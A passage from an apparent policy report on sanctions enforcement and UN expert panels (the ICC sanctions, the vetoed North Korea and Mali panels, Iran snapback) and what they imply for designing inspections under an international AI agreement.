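The US administration first sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, then four of the court's judges in June 2025 (JURIST, *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials*, 2025). In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the court as a whole.

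According to the notice reposted in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), 17 people and organisations had already been sanctioned under the order. Thirteen were current or former court staff. The rest were three Palestinian human rights groups and Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. Special rapporteurs, much like the members of a sanctions panel, are specialists who report to the UN but are not its employees.

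The sanctions have disrupted the lives of officials who live and work in Europe. Neither France nor the UN had sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, but he told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. He also had trouble paying by card, because the main card networks are American.

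Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the October sanctions cut the court itself off from American banks, technology companies and the use of dollars. American companies have six months to end their dealings with the court, so the sanctions will take full effect on 7 April 2027. The Treasury also issued four licences, which Mr. Sanctions reposted, permitting certain transactions, including some involving pensions, detainees, telecommunications and business software.

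Some of the damage came before the deadline. Naharnet's *Under sanctions from Washington, International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports that payments to victims of crimes were delayed. A project to give victims medical care fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation withdrew because of the sanctions. The court's members also had to move their annual meeting from UN headquarters in New York to The Hague. Seven countries announced in the past year that they were leaving the court, although only Chad reportedly cited the United States specifically.

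European banks can legally serve the International Criminal Court under their own laws, but they too have American accounts to protect. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) lists banks, insurers and technology companies among those at risk of secondary sanctions. The court could soon be unable to use basic banking services, according to Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026). Both organisations campaign for the court and have reason to stress the danger, but the companies that left Iran in 2018 behaved much as they fear.

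In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to extend the Blocking Statute to the ICC sanctions before the American licence expires. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option", but given its record on Iran, it might be less powerful than that. Amnesty and others want the court to have access to the European Central Bank. This would be more useful because a central bank does not depend on American customers and Washington would hesitate to sanction it. But the court's staff and suppliers would still need ordinary banks willing to accept the court's payments.

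American judges have limited the sanctions in some respects. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration may not punish Americans for giving evidence of Israeli war crimes to the ICC or information to Albanese (Hurowitz, 2026, *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*). The ruling protects all Americans, while earlier ones covered only the people who sued. It rests on the constitutional right to free speech, so it offers little protection to a Dutch bank.

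A court victory against US sanctions may not last, as Albanese's own case shows. On 13 May 2026 a federal judge ruled that the sanctions on her violated her right to free expression, and the Treasury took her off its list. The Treasury restored the sanctions on 27 May after an appeals court suspended the ruling (Firmin, *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights*, 2026). In June the appeals court let them stand while the lawsuit continued, according to Israel National News (*US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese*, 2026). MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the ICC's judges are also suing.

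An AI agency that relied on US banks to punish violators could therefore lose access to those banks itself. If its inspectors accused a developer from the US or an allied country, the US government could sanction the inspectors personally. Immunity under the agency's treaty would not stop a bank from closing their accounts unless US law exempted them.

### Where the pressure weakens

American financial power depends on banks having dollar business they want to keep. In 2012 the US Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank, for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun had few reasons to deal with the United States, so it kept handling China's trade with Iran for years. After 2018, small Chinese refineries with little American business became important buyers of Iranian oil, often paying in yuan.

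Paying in another currency does not always avoid the effect of US sanctions. Most trade between Russia and China is now in yuan and roubles, and China has its own system for clearing yuan payments between countries. But in December 2023 President Biden threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, including payments in yuan. The banks could have made the yuan payments without going through New York, but they did not want to lose their dollar accounts. Russian companies turned to smaller banks and middlemen, which made trade slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

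Cryptocurrency transfers don't go through correspondent accounts, which is one reason North Korea steals so much cryptocurrency. No one can freeze a balance on the Bitcoin network. But thieves usually need to exchange their coins for ordinary money, and governments can regulate the exchanges and prosecute the brokers. Companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze tokens, and some do when American investigators ask.

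A very large bank is hard to punish because cutting it off would hurt too many other people. Section 311 requires the Treasury to consider whether its measures would significantly harm the international payment system. That was hardly a concern when the target was a Macau bank with eight branches, but the United States has never cut off one of China's four largest banks.

If banks stopped handling their payments, some AI developers would suffer far more than others. A developer that sold subscriptions abroad and bought foreign chips could lose a lot, while a state laboratory that used domestic chips and paid its staff and suppliers in its own currency might barely be affected.

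## How a veto ended the North Korea panel

The UN panel that traced the Chong Chon Gang to its operator closed on 30 April 2024, a month after Russia vetoed its renewal. The veto could end the panel because its mandate had to be renewed every year. The sanctions it monitored are still in force. They have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

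### The panel and its last report

The Council created the panel in resolution 1874, which all fifteen members supported on 12 June 2009 after North Korea's second nuclear test. The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1874 (2009)* (2009) also barred North Korea from exporting any arms and allowed other states to sell it only small arms. Russia voted for the export ban that other governments later accused it of helping North Korea break.

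The Council initially asked for a panel of seven experts for one year, according to a UN press release. It raised the number to eight in 2013. By custom, the panel included a national of each permanent member and one each from Japan and South Korea. The experts analysed information from governments, UN bodies and others, and recommended people and companies for the sanctions list. They published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to a document from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

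The last report, S/2024/215, appeared on 7 March 2024 and ran to 615 pages. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) reviews its main findings. By the end of September 2023, North Korea had probably imported two or three times the refined oil the UN allowed for the whole year, and it had probably exceeded the cap in each of the five previous years. The panel was also investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, which had brought in about $3 billion over six years. Some governments told the panel that such thefts supplied half of North Korea's foreign income, though outsiders cannot check that estimate.

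The panel also investigated two cargo ships, the Angara and the Maria. Governments had told the panel that the Angara, known for carrying ammunition, had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay in Russia's far east. The ship had delivered 300 of them to a Russian naval facility on 12 September 2023. Other information suggested that the cargo was explosive and that trains then took it to a military depot near the front in Ukraine. The reviewer found no irrefutable direct evidence that the containers held weapons, but thought the panel had come very close to proving that they did.

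Stronger evidence came in the panel's last days, after Russia had cast its veto. Euromaidan Press, citing Reuters, reports that the panel's experts determined that debris from a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 came from a North Korean Hwasong-11 series ballistic missile. The experts could not independently establish who had fired it or from where.

### The talks of March 2024

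The United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea, circulated a renewal text on 26 February 2024. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations that followed. Members met on 1, 7 and 14 March. The United States then twice put a draft "under silence", meaning that members accept a text unless someone objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected both times. The United States scheduled a vote on a fifth draft for 22 March, but postponed it shortly beforehand to allow more time. The text did not change during the six-day delay.

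China wanted the panel to report once a year instead of twice, and only after the sanctions committee had endorsed its findings. Committees decide by consensus, so the endorsement requirement would have let any one member block a report. China also wanted the committee to report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them.

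The United States made some concessions in the final draft, published as the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024). The draft would have extended the panel until 30 April 2025 and given China its 120 days. The panel would still have written a midterm report, but it would have been confidential, and other UN members would have received an oral briefing. The Council would also have said it was prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025, and to strengthen, modify, suspend or lift them depending on North Korea's compliance.

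That offer was much weaker than the sunset clause Russia wanted. After a review, the United States could still have vetoed any resolution to end the sanctions. Under a sunset clause, the sanctions would have expired unless the Council renewed them, and Russia could have vetoed the renewal. Accepting the other side's version would have meant giving up control over the sanctions, so further drafting probably would not have produced an agreement.

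On 28 March thirteen members voted for the draft, Russia voted against and China abstained.

### Russia's case for the veto

Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador, told the Council that the sanctions were "losing [their] relevance" because conditions around the Korean peninsula had changed fundamentally. According to the UN's account of the meeting, he said they had neither achieved their aims nor encouraged dialogue, and were a heavy burden on North Korea's people. He accused the panel of serving the West by printing biased information, analysing newspaper headlines and assessing poor-quality photographs. Russia's foreign ministry later called the panel an "obedient tool" of North Korea's opponents and blamed the West for its end, according to NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an ‘obedient tool’ of North Korea’s foes*.

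The sanctions had not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, as Nebenzya said, but they may still have slowed its missile programme. Davenport (2024) notes in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that the panel found North Korea was making more of its own missile equipment but still relied on illegal imports for certain materials. Russia had also helped to weaken the sanctions it now called ineffective. According to 38 North, 55 states had called for action over North Korea's oil imports, and Russia and China had blocked it.

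The effect on ordinary North Koreans is difficult to measure, partly because the government had closed the border during the COVID-19 pandemic and most foreign aid workers had left. George Lopez, an American who served on the panel in 2010–2011 and 2022–2023, defends its record in USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*. He says the panel's evidence often contradicted Russia's claims of a humanitarian disaster, and that its work led to new exemptions. Lopez is not a neutral witness, but anyone worried about the harm sanctions do had a reason to keep the panel, because aid organisations gave it information that they could not publish themselves.

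Nebenzya also claimed, wrongly, that only North Korea faced open-ended sanctions with no provision for changing them. The arms embargo on the Houthis has no expiry date either, and the Council had said in earlier resolutions that it was ready to ease the measures on North Korea if the country complied. He had a better point that this provision is hard to use. China and Russia proposed some relief in 2021, but the Council never adopted it, and the United States, France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed it. A government that complies with UN demands therefore cannot be sure of getting anything in return.

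The charge of bias also has some basis. Much of the evidence about the Angara came from governments, and those opposed to Russia's war had the most reason to supply it. But Russia and China both had nationals on the panel and could influence it in other ways. Lopez says that in 2023 China would not let the panel continue unless it replaced its British coordinator. The complaint about headlines and poor photographs also does not apply to the missile from Kharkiv, which the experts identified from its debris.

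### China's abstention

China agreed with much of what Russia said. Its representative told the Council that harsh sanctions had increased tensions and worsened conditions in North Korea, and that sanctions should not be "set in stone". China also supported an annual review and asked members to reconsider the relief it had proposed in 2021.

None of this explains why China abstained instead of voting against the draft. It may have abstained because it had already won some of the changes it wanted, including the longer reporting cycle. It also had no need to veto a draft that Russia was going to veto anyway. By abstaining, China avoided defending the panel and left Russia to take most of the blame. The American representative criticised China too, but said that Moscow "owns this failure".

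### Whether Russia was hiding its own violations

The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom accused Russia of silencing the panel because of the panel's reporting on Russia's own violations (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). South Korea's ambassador told the Council that the veto was almost like destroying a security camera to avoid getting caught.

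The timing supports them. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for fourteen years. Then, in the spring of 2023, the panel published a short passage and a photograph about rail traffic between North Korea and Russia, which it linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company. Lopez says this angered Russia. According to Davenport, Russia objected to the panel's work at that year's renewal and tried to narrow it. The panel's much more detailed findings on the Angara appeared three weeks before the veto. North Korea and Russia have since confirmed that North Korea gave Russia the kind of military support the panel was investigating.

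Concealment alone does not explain the sunset clause. If the United States had accepted it and Russia had kept its side of the bargain, the panel could have gone on investigating Russia for another year. South Korea's ambassador thought that Russia had deliberately set a condition the others could not accept. That may be so, but Russia also had a broader interest in weakening the sanctions. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* describes the veto as the third step in dismantling them, after Russia had stopped complying and blocked new resolutions against North Korean missile tests. Russia probably wanted both to stop the reports and to loosen the sanctions, and the public record does not show which mattered more to it.

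The UN Charter did not prevent Russia from voting on the mandate of a panel that was investigating it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but this rule does not cover votes on sanctions. The founders of an AI agreement could bar a state under investigation from voting on the investigators' mandate, but powerful states might refuse to join on those terms. The members would also need a way to decide when an investigation had begun, because otherwise a state could use a weak accusation to take away a rival's vote.

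### What remained after the panel closed

The sanctions committee kept its members, its list and its power to grant exemptions, and every state still has a legal duty to enforce the sanctions. On 13 November 2026 the committee made an amendment concerning the Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies, according to the UN notice that Mr. Sanctions reposted. The Council had listed Mansudae in 2017 for sending North Korean workers abroad to build statues and monuments, which earned money for the government.

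Any committee member could have blocked the amendment, so Russia and China evidently still allowed some routine business. But updating an existing entry is much easier than adding a new one. The veto cannot explain why the list had stopped growing by 2024, because the committee stopped adding names in 2018, when it still had its panel.

The panel's regular public reports ended with its mandate. Lopez thinks the greatest loss is the twice-yearly account that covered North Korea's weapons programmes together with the shipping, overseas workers and hidden finances that supported them. The United States can collect much of this information with its satellites and intelligence agencies, but a small state's port authority may have depended on the panel to learn which ships to inspect. The panel never enforced anything itself, and governments and banks can still act without it, though they no longer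 have a UN-appointed investigator. 38 North therefore overstated the panel's role when it predicted that the UN sanctions would no longer be enforceable.

Some governments looked for a way around the veto within the UN. Since 2022, every veto has led to a debate in the General Assembly, where no member has a veto. In the debate on this veto, several delegations asked the Assembly to consider keeping the panel's functions going after 30 April, according to a UN (2024) summary. The Assembly had set up an investigative body for Syria in 2016, but Lopez said the idea of doing the same for North Korea seemed to have lost momentum. Another proposal was for the committee's chair to ask a group of states to investigate. This would have needed the committee's consensus, so Russia and China could have blocked it. Eleven states later formed a monitoring team outside the UN.

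### Mali, Sudan and Al-Shabaab

Russia had already ended one panel, on Mali, by veto. In 2017, at Mali's request, the Council had authorised a travel ban and an asset freeze against people who obstructed the country's 2015 peace agreement. Only eight people were on the list. By 2023 Mali had a military government that worked with Wagner and had kept the panel out since revoking the panel's visas in June 2022.

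On 3 August 2023 the panel reported that Malian soldiers, local militias and foreign personnel, presumably from Wagner, had committed sexual violence that appeared systematic. According to Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023), Mali asked the Council on 16 August to end the sanctions, saying that the reasons for them no longer existed, and accused the panel of hostility and bias. The same source says the United Arab Emirates apparently offered changes to the length of the panel's mandate and the number of experts, among other things, but members still could not agree.

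The vote on 30 August had the same tally as the later one on North Korea, with thirteen members in favour, Russia against and China abstaining. Unlike the North Korea veto, this one also ended the sanctions, because they were up for renewal too. Russia then put forward its own draft, which would have kept the sanctions for a final year but dissolved the panel. According to the UN's record, Russia cast the only vote for it, Japan voted against and the other thirteen members abstained.

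Russia's draft is better evidence of its aims than its speeches are. Mali wanted both the sanctions and the panel gone, but Russia was willing to keep the sanctions for a year without a panel to monitor them. That is hard to reconcile with its claim to be defending Mali's wishes, and it is consistent with the American accusation that Russia wanted to suppress reporting on Wagner. Russia also cannot easily describe the panel as a Western project, because Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique all voted to keep it.

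Fourteen members declined to support Russia's draft, which left neither sanctions nor a panel in place. Accepting it would have kept eight people under restrictions for another year, but it would also have shown that a permanent member could remove the investigators from a sanctions regime and keep the rest. Refusing was reasonable, though it did not stop Russia from vetoing the North Korea panel seven months later.

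In the Sudan negotiations of 2026, it was the United States that wanted to change the sanctions. It proposed an embargo that would have covered the whole country and restricted supplies of drones and of technology with both civilian and military uses. It withdrew the plan for lack of broad support, according to Boechat (2026), in *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December after US withdraws wider arms embargo*. Several members would have preferred an ordinary one-year renewal. Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026) reports that on 8 October the Council instead agreed unanimously to a second short extension, which keeps the panel until 11 January 2027, a month longer than the sanctions.

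Russia would probably have vetoed a short extension of the North Korea panel too, because Nebenzya saw no "added value" in the panel's work. Malta's representative said in March 2024 that most members had supported an extension without changes. Short extensions help when members disagree about the sanctions but still want them monitored. They also make the monitoring worse. The Libya panel waited six months for visas, and experts with a mandate of two or three months could not plan a visit that took so long to arrange.

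The Sudan case also suggests what Russia's sunset clause might have done to the sanctions on North Korea. The Sudan sanctions had no end date either until the Council added one in 2023. Since then, any permanent member has been able to end them by vetoing a renewal.

By contrast, on 30 November 2026 the Council unanimously renewed the panel that monitors sanctions on Al-Shabaab, this time for thirteen months. No permanent member has a reason to protect Al-Shabaab, and Somalia's government is at war with it. Somalia had long resented the UN arms embargo on its own forces, but the Council lifted that in December 2023 and kept the restrictions on Al-Shabaab. The government now has much less reason to object to the experts.

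### When a panel survives

| Panel and vote | Result of the vote | What was at stake for permanent members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2023 | 13 for, Russia against, China abstaining | Reports on Wagner, Russia's partner in Mali | Panel and sanctions ended |
| North Korea, March 2024 | 13 for, Russia against, China abstaining | Reports on arms for Russia's war in Ukraine | Panel ended, sanctions remain |
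| Libya, April 2026 | Unanimous | Criticism of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States for incomplete information | Panel renewed for 16 months |
| Sudan, October 2026 | Unanimous | A dispute over the scope of the embargo | Panel extended for two months |
| Al-Shabaab, November 2026 | Unanimous | Little | Panel renewed for 13 months |

These five votes suggest that a panel survives unless a permanent member dislikes its work enough to cast a public veto. The panels on Mali and North Korea ended even though each had thirteen votes in favor. A panel can sometimes criticize a permanent member and survive, since Russia voted to renew the Libya panel weeks after the panel had named Russia for non-compliance. But the Libya panel had accused Russia only of giving incomplete information, whereas the North Korea panel was investigating a supply of weapons for a war that Russia was fighting.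 Permanent members also had a strong interest in stopping the work of the Iran panel, which received a double veto in September 2026.

Five cases are too few to be conclusive, and they leave out panels that governments weakened without a vote, as Russia did in 2021 by placing holds on experts for the Central African Republic. Some panels may also survive because they avoid the subjects most likely to provoke a permanent member.

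The Council could have protected the North Korea panel in 2009 by giving it the same open-ended mandate as the sanctions. Russia would then have needed a resolution to close it, and the United States could have vetoed that. Russia and China might not have agreed to such a panel, since a one-year term let them support one without a long commitment. Regular renewals also give the Council a chance to update a panel's tasks or close one that has stopped being useful. With an open-ended mandate, a single permanent member could keep a useless panel going for decades by vetoing its closure.

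For an AI agreement, a better compromise would be to give inspectors a standing mandate, review their work every few years, and require a large majority to end the mandate. Members could then change the inspectors' tasks without risking the loss of the inspectors altogether. The agreement would still need to guarantee access separately, because a government can shut inspectors out while their mandate is in force, as Mali did for more than a year before the veto.

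## Iran: sanctions restored, monitors blocked

In March 2024 a single vote against renewal ended the North Korea panel. In a 2015 resolution on Iran, however, the Council had adopted a rule that prevented any permanent member from using its veto to stop sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this rule, called snapback, in 2025. The sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A year later the revived panel of experts meant to monitor them still had no members, and the same two countries vetoed its renewal.

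### How snapback reverses the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal on 20 July in resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The resolution allowed the UN's earlier sanctions to be lifted. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

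Snapback gets around this by changing the question the Council votes on. Any state in the deal can complain that another is seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council must then vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If it does not adopt the draft, all the old provisions apply again as before, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2025). This happens even if the Council does nothing. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to end the relief, but not to stop the sanctions from returning.

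Either France or the United Kingdom could have restored the sanctions alone by complaining and then vetoing the draft. Germany has no veto, so its complaint would have restored them only if a permanent member vetoed the draft or fewer than nine members supported it.

| Day | Rule in resolution 2231 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A state in the deal notifies the Council of its complaint | France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so on 28 August |
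| 10 | If no member has submitted a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council president must | South Korea, as president, introduced one on 8 September |
| By 30 | The Council votes on the draft | The draft failed on 19 September |
| After 30 | At midnight GMT the old sanctions return unless the Council has adopted the draft | They returned at 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York |

### The votes of September 2025

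The three European governments had little time left to use snapback, which was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Russia was also about to take over the Council presidency for October, which would have given it control of the timetable.

The Europeans based their complaint on Iran's enriched uranium. By June 2025 Iran had more than 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to the UK Parliament's *Iran Sanctions* (2025). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60. The Europeans offered to delay snapback if Iran accounted for the uranium, let inspectors back in and resumed direct talks with the United States, but Iran did not meet those conditions.

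According to Security Council Report, South Korea's draft had one operative paragraph, under which the earlier sanctions would "remain terminated". On 19 September it received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. The Western permanent members voted against it, but with only four votes in favour it would have failed even without their opposition.

A week later China and Russia proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 for six months, until April 2026. The vote tally was the same, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned the following evening, when it was already 28 September in London, so some governments give that date.

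Six earlier resolutions came back into force. They require Iran to stop enriching uranium, ban arms transfers to and from the country, restrict its trade in nuclear and missile technology, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. Their return also revived, on paper, the sanctions committee created by resolution 1737 and the panel of experts created by resolution 1929.

### The two legal cases

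Russia and China maintain that none of this had any legal effect. Their first argument is that the three European states had no right to complain. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Council meeting on 12 March, records Russia's argument that a state that breaks an agreement cannot use it against another party. Russia said the Europeans had broken this one by failing to deliver the economic benefits Iran was promised and by keeping up their own sanctions after October 2023, when they were supposed to lift more of them.

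Russia also said that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which its members are supposed to go through before anyone goes to the Council. The Europeans say they started that procedure in 2020, but Russia says it never properly began.

The other argument is that if the complaint was void, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, the Council stopped considering Iran's nuclear programme, and the old sanctions permanently ended. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated this argument in September 2026, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026).

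France, Germany and the United Kingdom, supported by the United States and most of the Council, answer that they belonged to the deal, that Iran had clearly broken it and that the Council followed each step of the procedure. They also deny that resolution 2231 has expired. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the resolution would have ended the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue on 18 October only if nobody had activated snapback. Whether the resolution expired therefore depends on whether the complaint that Iran had broken the deal was valid.

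The wording of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. It lets the complaining state judge whether the failure is serious enough, and it only "encourages" the parties to settle disputes through the deal's own procedure. Russia's case is stronger under the deal itself, under which a complaining state should describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. It is debatable whether a process begun in 2020 and never finished meets that test. The claim that a state in breach cannot complain is weaker, because international courts have never settled whether such a general rule exists.

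No court can impose a ruling on whether the sanctions were validly restored, though the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding opinion. Much therefore depended on who accepted that the sanctions were back. The Secretariat told UN members that the resolutions had returned and put the committee's website and sanctions list back online, which Russia called illegal. The Secretariat had declined to act in 2020, when the United States alone claimed to have triggered snapback.

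### A committee that two members say does not exist

The revived committee has no chair because of the wider dispute over committee posts, and it held no meetings in about its first five months. According to Security Council Report, a US draft report from March 2026 recorded only that the committee had received nine requests to exempt money from the asset freeze and had objected to none. China and Russia answered each request by repeating that they did not recognise the committee. They had little reason to object, since an exemption releases Iranian money.

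Resolution 1737 requires a report every 90 days, but committee members have to agree on it, and China and Russia blocked it. They also blocked the Council's programme of work for March because it included a briefing on the committee. The United States held the Council presidency that month and was standing in as the committee's chair.

The United States called the meeting anyway, and Russia demanded a vote on whether to hold it. Russia and China could not veto the agenda and lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The American representative argued that by objecting to the report, Russia and China had shown that the committee existed. This argument was rhetorical, since both countries had denied the committee's existence every time they wrote to it. According to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation*, Russia forced another vote in July, on a meeting about resolution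 2231, and lost by the same margin.

The majority won these votes and so could discuss the sanctions, but it could not make the committee act. Updating the sanctions list and appointing the panel's experts both require consensus. In April China and Russia opposed an American request to update entries on the list and rejected the experts the Secretariat had proposed. Most names on the list date from 2006 to 2010, so a bank that relies on it may be screening for companies that have since closed or changed their names.

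### The double veto of September 2026

The committee has no end date, but the panel has always had a limited term. Snapback restored that limit along with the other old provisions, and the panel's new term ended on 26 September 2026.

Russia and China's veto of the renewal was predictable. On 9 September the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. The next day Western members called for a committee chair and experts. Nebenzya answered that Russia would not let sanctions on Iran return "under any circumstances", according to The National.

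On 17 September the Council voted on an American draft to extend the panel for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Nebenzya said that Russia and China had strongly urged the United States not to hold the vote, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The mandate would have ended nine days later without a vote, so the United States lost nothing by insisting on one and made both countries cast their vetoes in public.

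Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. The United States accuses Russia of repeatedly buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran, and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, after the arms embargo had returned. If these accusations are true, Russia had the same reason to stop this panel as it had to stop the one on North Korea.

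But Russia and China also had a reason that did not apply to North Korea. They had spent a year arguing that the Iran panel did not legally exist, and letting the Council renew it would have undercut that argument. This may explain why China voted against the draft even though a Russian veto was enough to defeat it. China had abstained in the 2024 vote on the North Korea panel, whose existence nobody disputed.

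The practical loss was also smaller than in 2024, when the closure of the North Korea panel ended a series of reports that governments and banks were using. Snapback revived the Iran panel, but the revived panel never had any members, so it published nothing. The veto removed the possibility of UN monitoring, which holds and objections had already prevented for a year.

### After the veto

The United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and focus on getting a chair appointed and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency. These were odd goals, because China and Russia can block both and had already done so.

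A body outside the UN committee would not need their consent. France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, said after the vote that his government would study how to ensure states enforced the sanctions. The Associated Press mentioned a possible monitoring team, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel, that would include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body.

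The General Assembly debated the veto that same day. Sarah MacIntosh, the British ambassador, said losing the panel would make the Council's and the committee's work harder. But she insisted the sanctions "remain fully in force" and are "binding on every Member State", according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, told the Assembly that snapback was flawed "both legally and procedurally". He blamed the crisis on the United States withdrawing from the deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, and said that China had "no selfish interests" (China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026)). China has long been the largest buyer of Iranian oil, so the last claim is hard to accept, although the UN sanctions do not ban that trade.

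The debate could not reverse the veto. Its formal result was a summary that the Assembly's president would send to the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

### Which states apply the sanctions

Many governments have acted without a working committee. The UK government says it reapplied 121 earlier listings of people and organisations linked to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, after adding more than 70 of its own. The European Union restored its sanctions on 29 September 2025, and Japan and Türkiye froze assets within days, even though Türkiye borders Iran and trades heavily with it. In January 2026 the United States and 40 other countries were moving to enforce the sanctions, according to Fine Day Radio's *US, 40 Nations Move To Enforce UN Sanctions on Iran*.

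The nine exemption requests are better evidence than any declaration, because a government has little reason to ask the committee for permission to release money unless it considers the money frozen. France told the Council in March that the requests and notifications had come from states in several of the UN's regional groups, so countries outside the West were also treating the committee as real.

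Public statements are less informative. On 9 June 2026 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined six Western countries in urging every UN member to apply the sanctions in full, as Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports. The Emirates' support could matter a great deal, because Iranian companies have long done business through Dubai. But the joint statement does not show whether banks there have closed any accounts, which a panel of experts could have asked them.

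Russia and China say the sanctions do not bind them. This leaves a large gap in the arms embargo, since Russia is one of Iran's main military partners. Their position matters less for bank accounts in Europe or Japan, which governments there can freeze under their own laws.

Iran rejects the sanctions. President Masoud Pezeshkian called their return "unfair, unjust, and illegal", and his government said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). By the summer of 2026, the agency had lost track of nuclear material and equipment at all of Iran's declared sites. Snapback was only part of the reason. Iran had restricted inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the war that began in February 2026 made inspections harder.

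The sanctions may still be useful in negotiations. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate limits on the nuclear programme. France said only a solid agreement would allow the Council to consider lifting its sanctions. But the fighting resumed, and by September the talks were deadlocked. If the two sides reach a deal, Russia and China may have to decide whether to vote to end sanctions that they say ended in 2025.

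### What a snapback clause for AI would need

An AI agreement could copy the reversed vote. Members could suspend some penalties when a country agreed to limit its AI training and open its data centres to inspectors. If the country later shut the inspectors out, the penalties could return unless members voted to keep them suspended, so its allies could not protect it with a veto.

Sanctions can return automatically, but the committee that oversees them needs a chair and the expert panel needs members. Resolution 2231 left those appointments to the Security Council's ordinary rules, so Russia and China, which had lost the vote on sanctions against Iran, could still block the monitoring. An AI agreement could make inspectors return automatically too. Experts from a list agreed in advance would take up their posts when the penalties returned, and stay until members voted to remove them.

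The agreement should also specify who decides whether a complaint is valid. A small group of judges could rule within the 30 days on whether the complaining state had completed the required steps. The losing side might ignore the ruling, as Russia and China might have done, but undecided governments would have a better basis for deciding than the great powers' competing claims.

It would be much harder to get the most powerful countries to accept such a clause against themselves. In 2015 Russia and China gave up the power to shield Iran from the return of sanctions, but they kept the power to shield themselves. An AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and each would be letting a rival start the countdown to sanctions against it.

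Even a government that signed such a clause could refuse to cooperate once the penalties returned. If the Iran panel had started work on the night of 27 September 2025, its members would still have needed Iran to grant them visas and Russia to answer their questions.

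## Monitoring by a coalition of states

Governments do not need the Security Council's permission to monitor UN sanctions together. Eleven governments have done this as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) since Russia's veto closed the UN panel on North Korea. The United States now wants a similar body for Iran.

### Who runs the team

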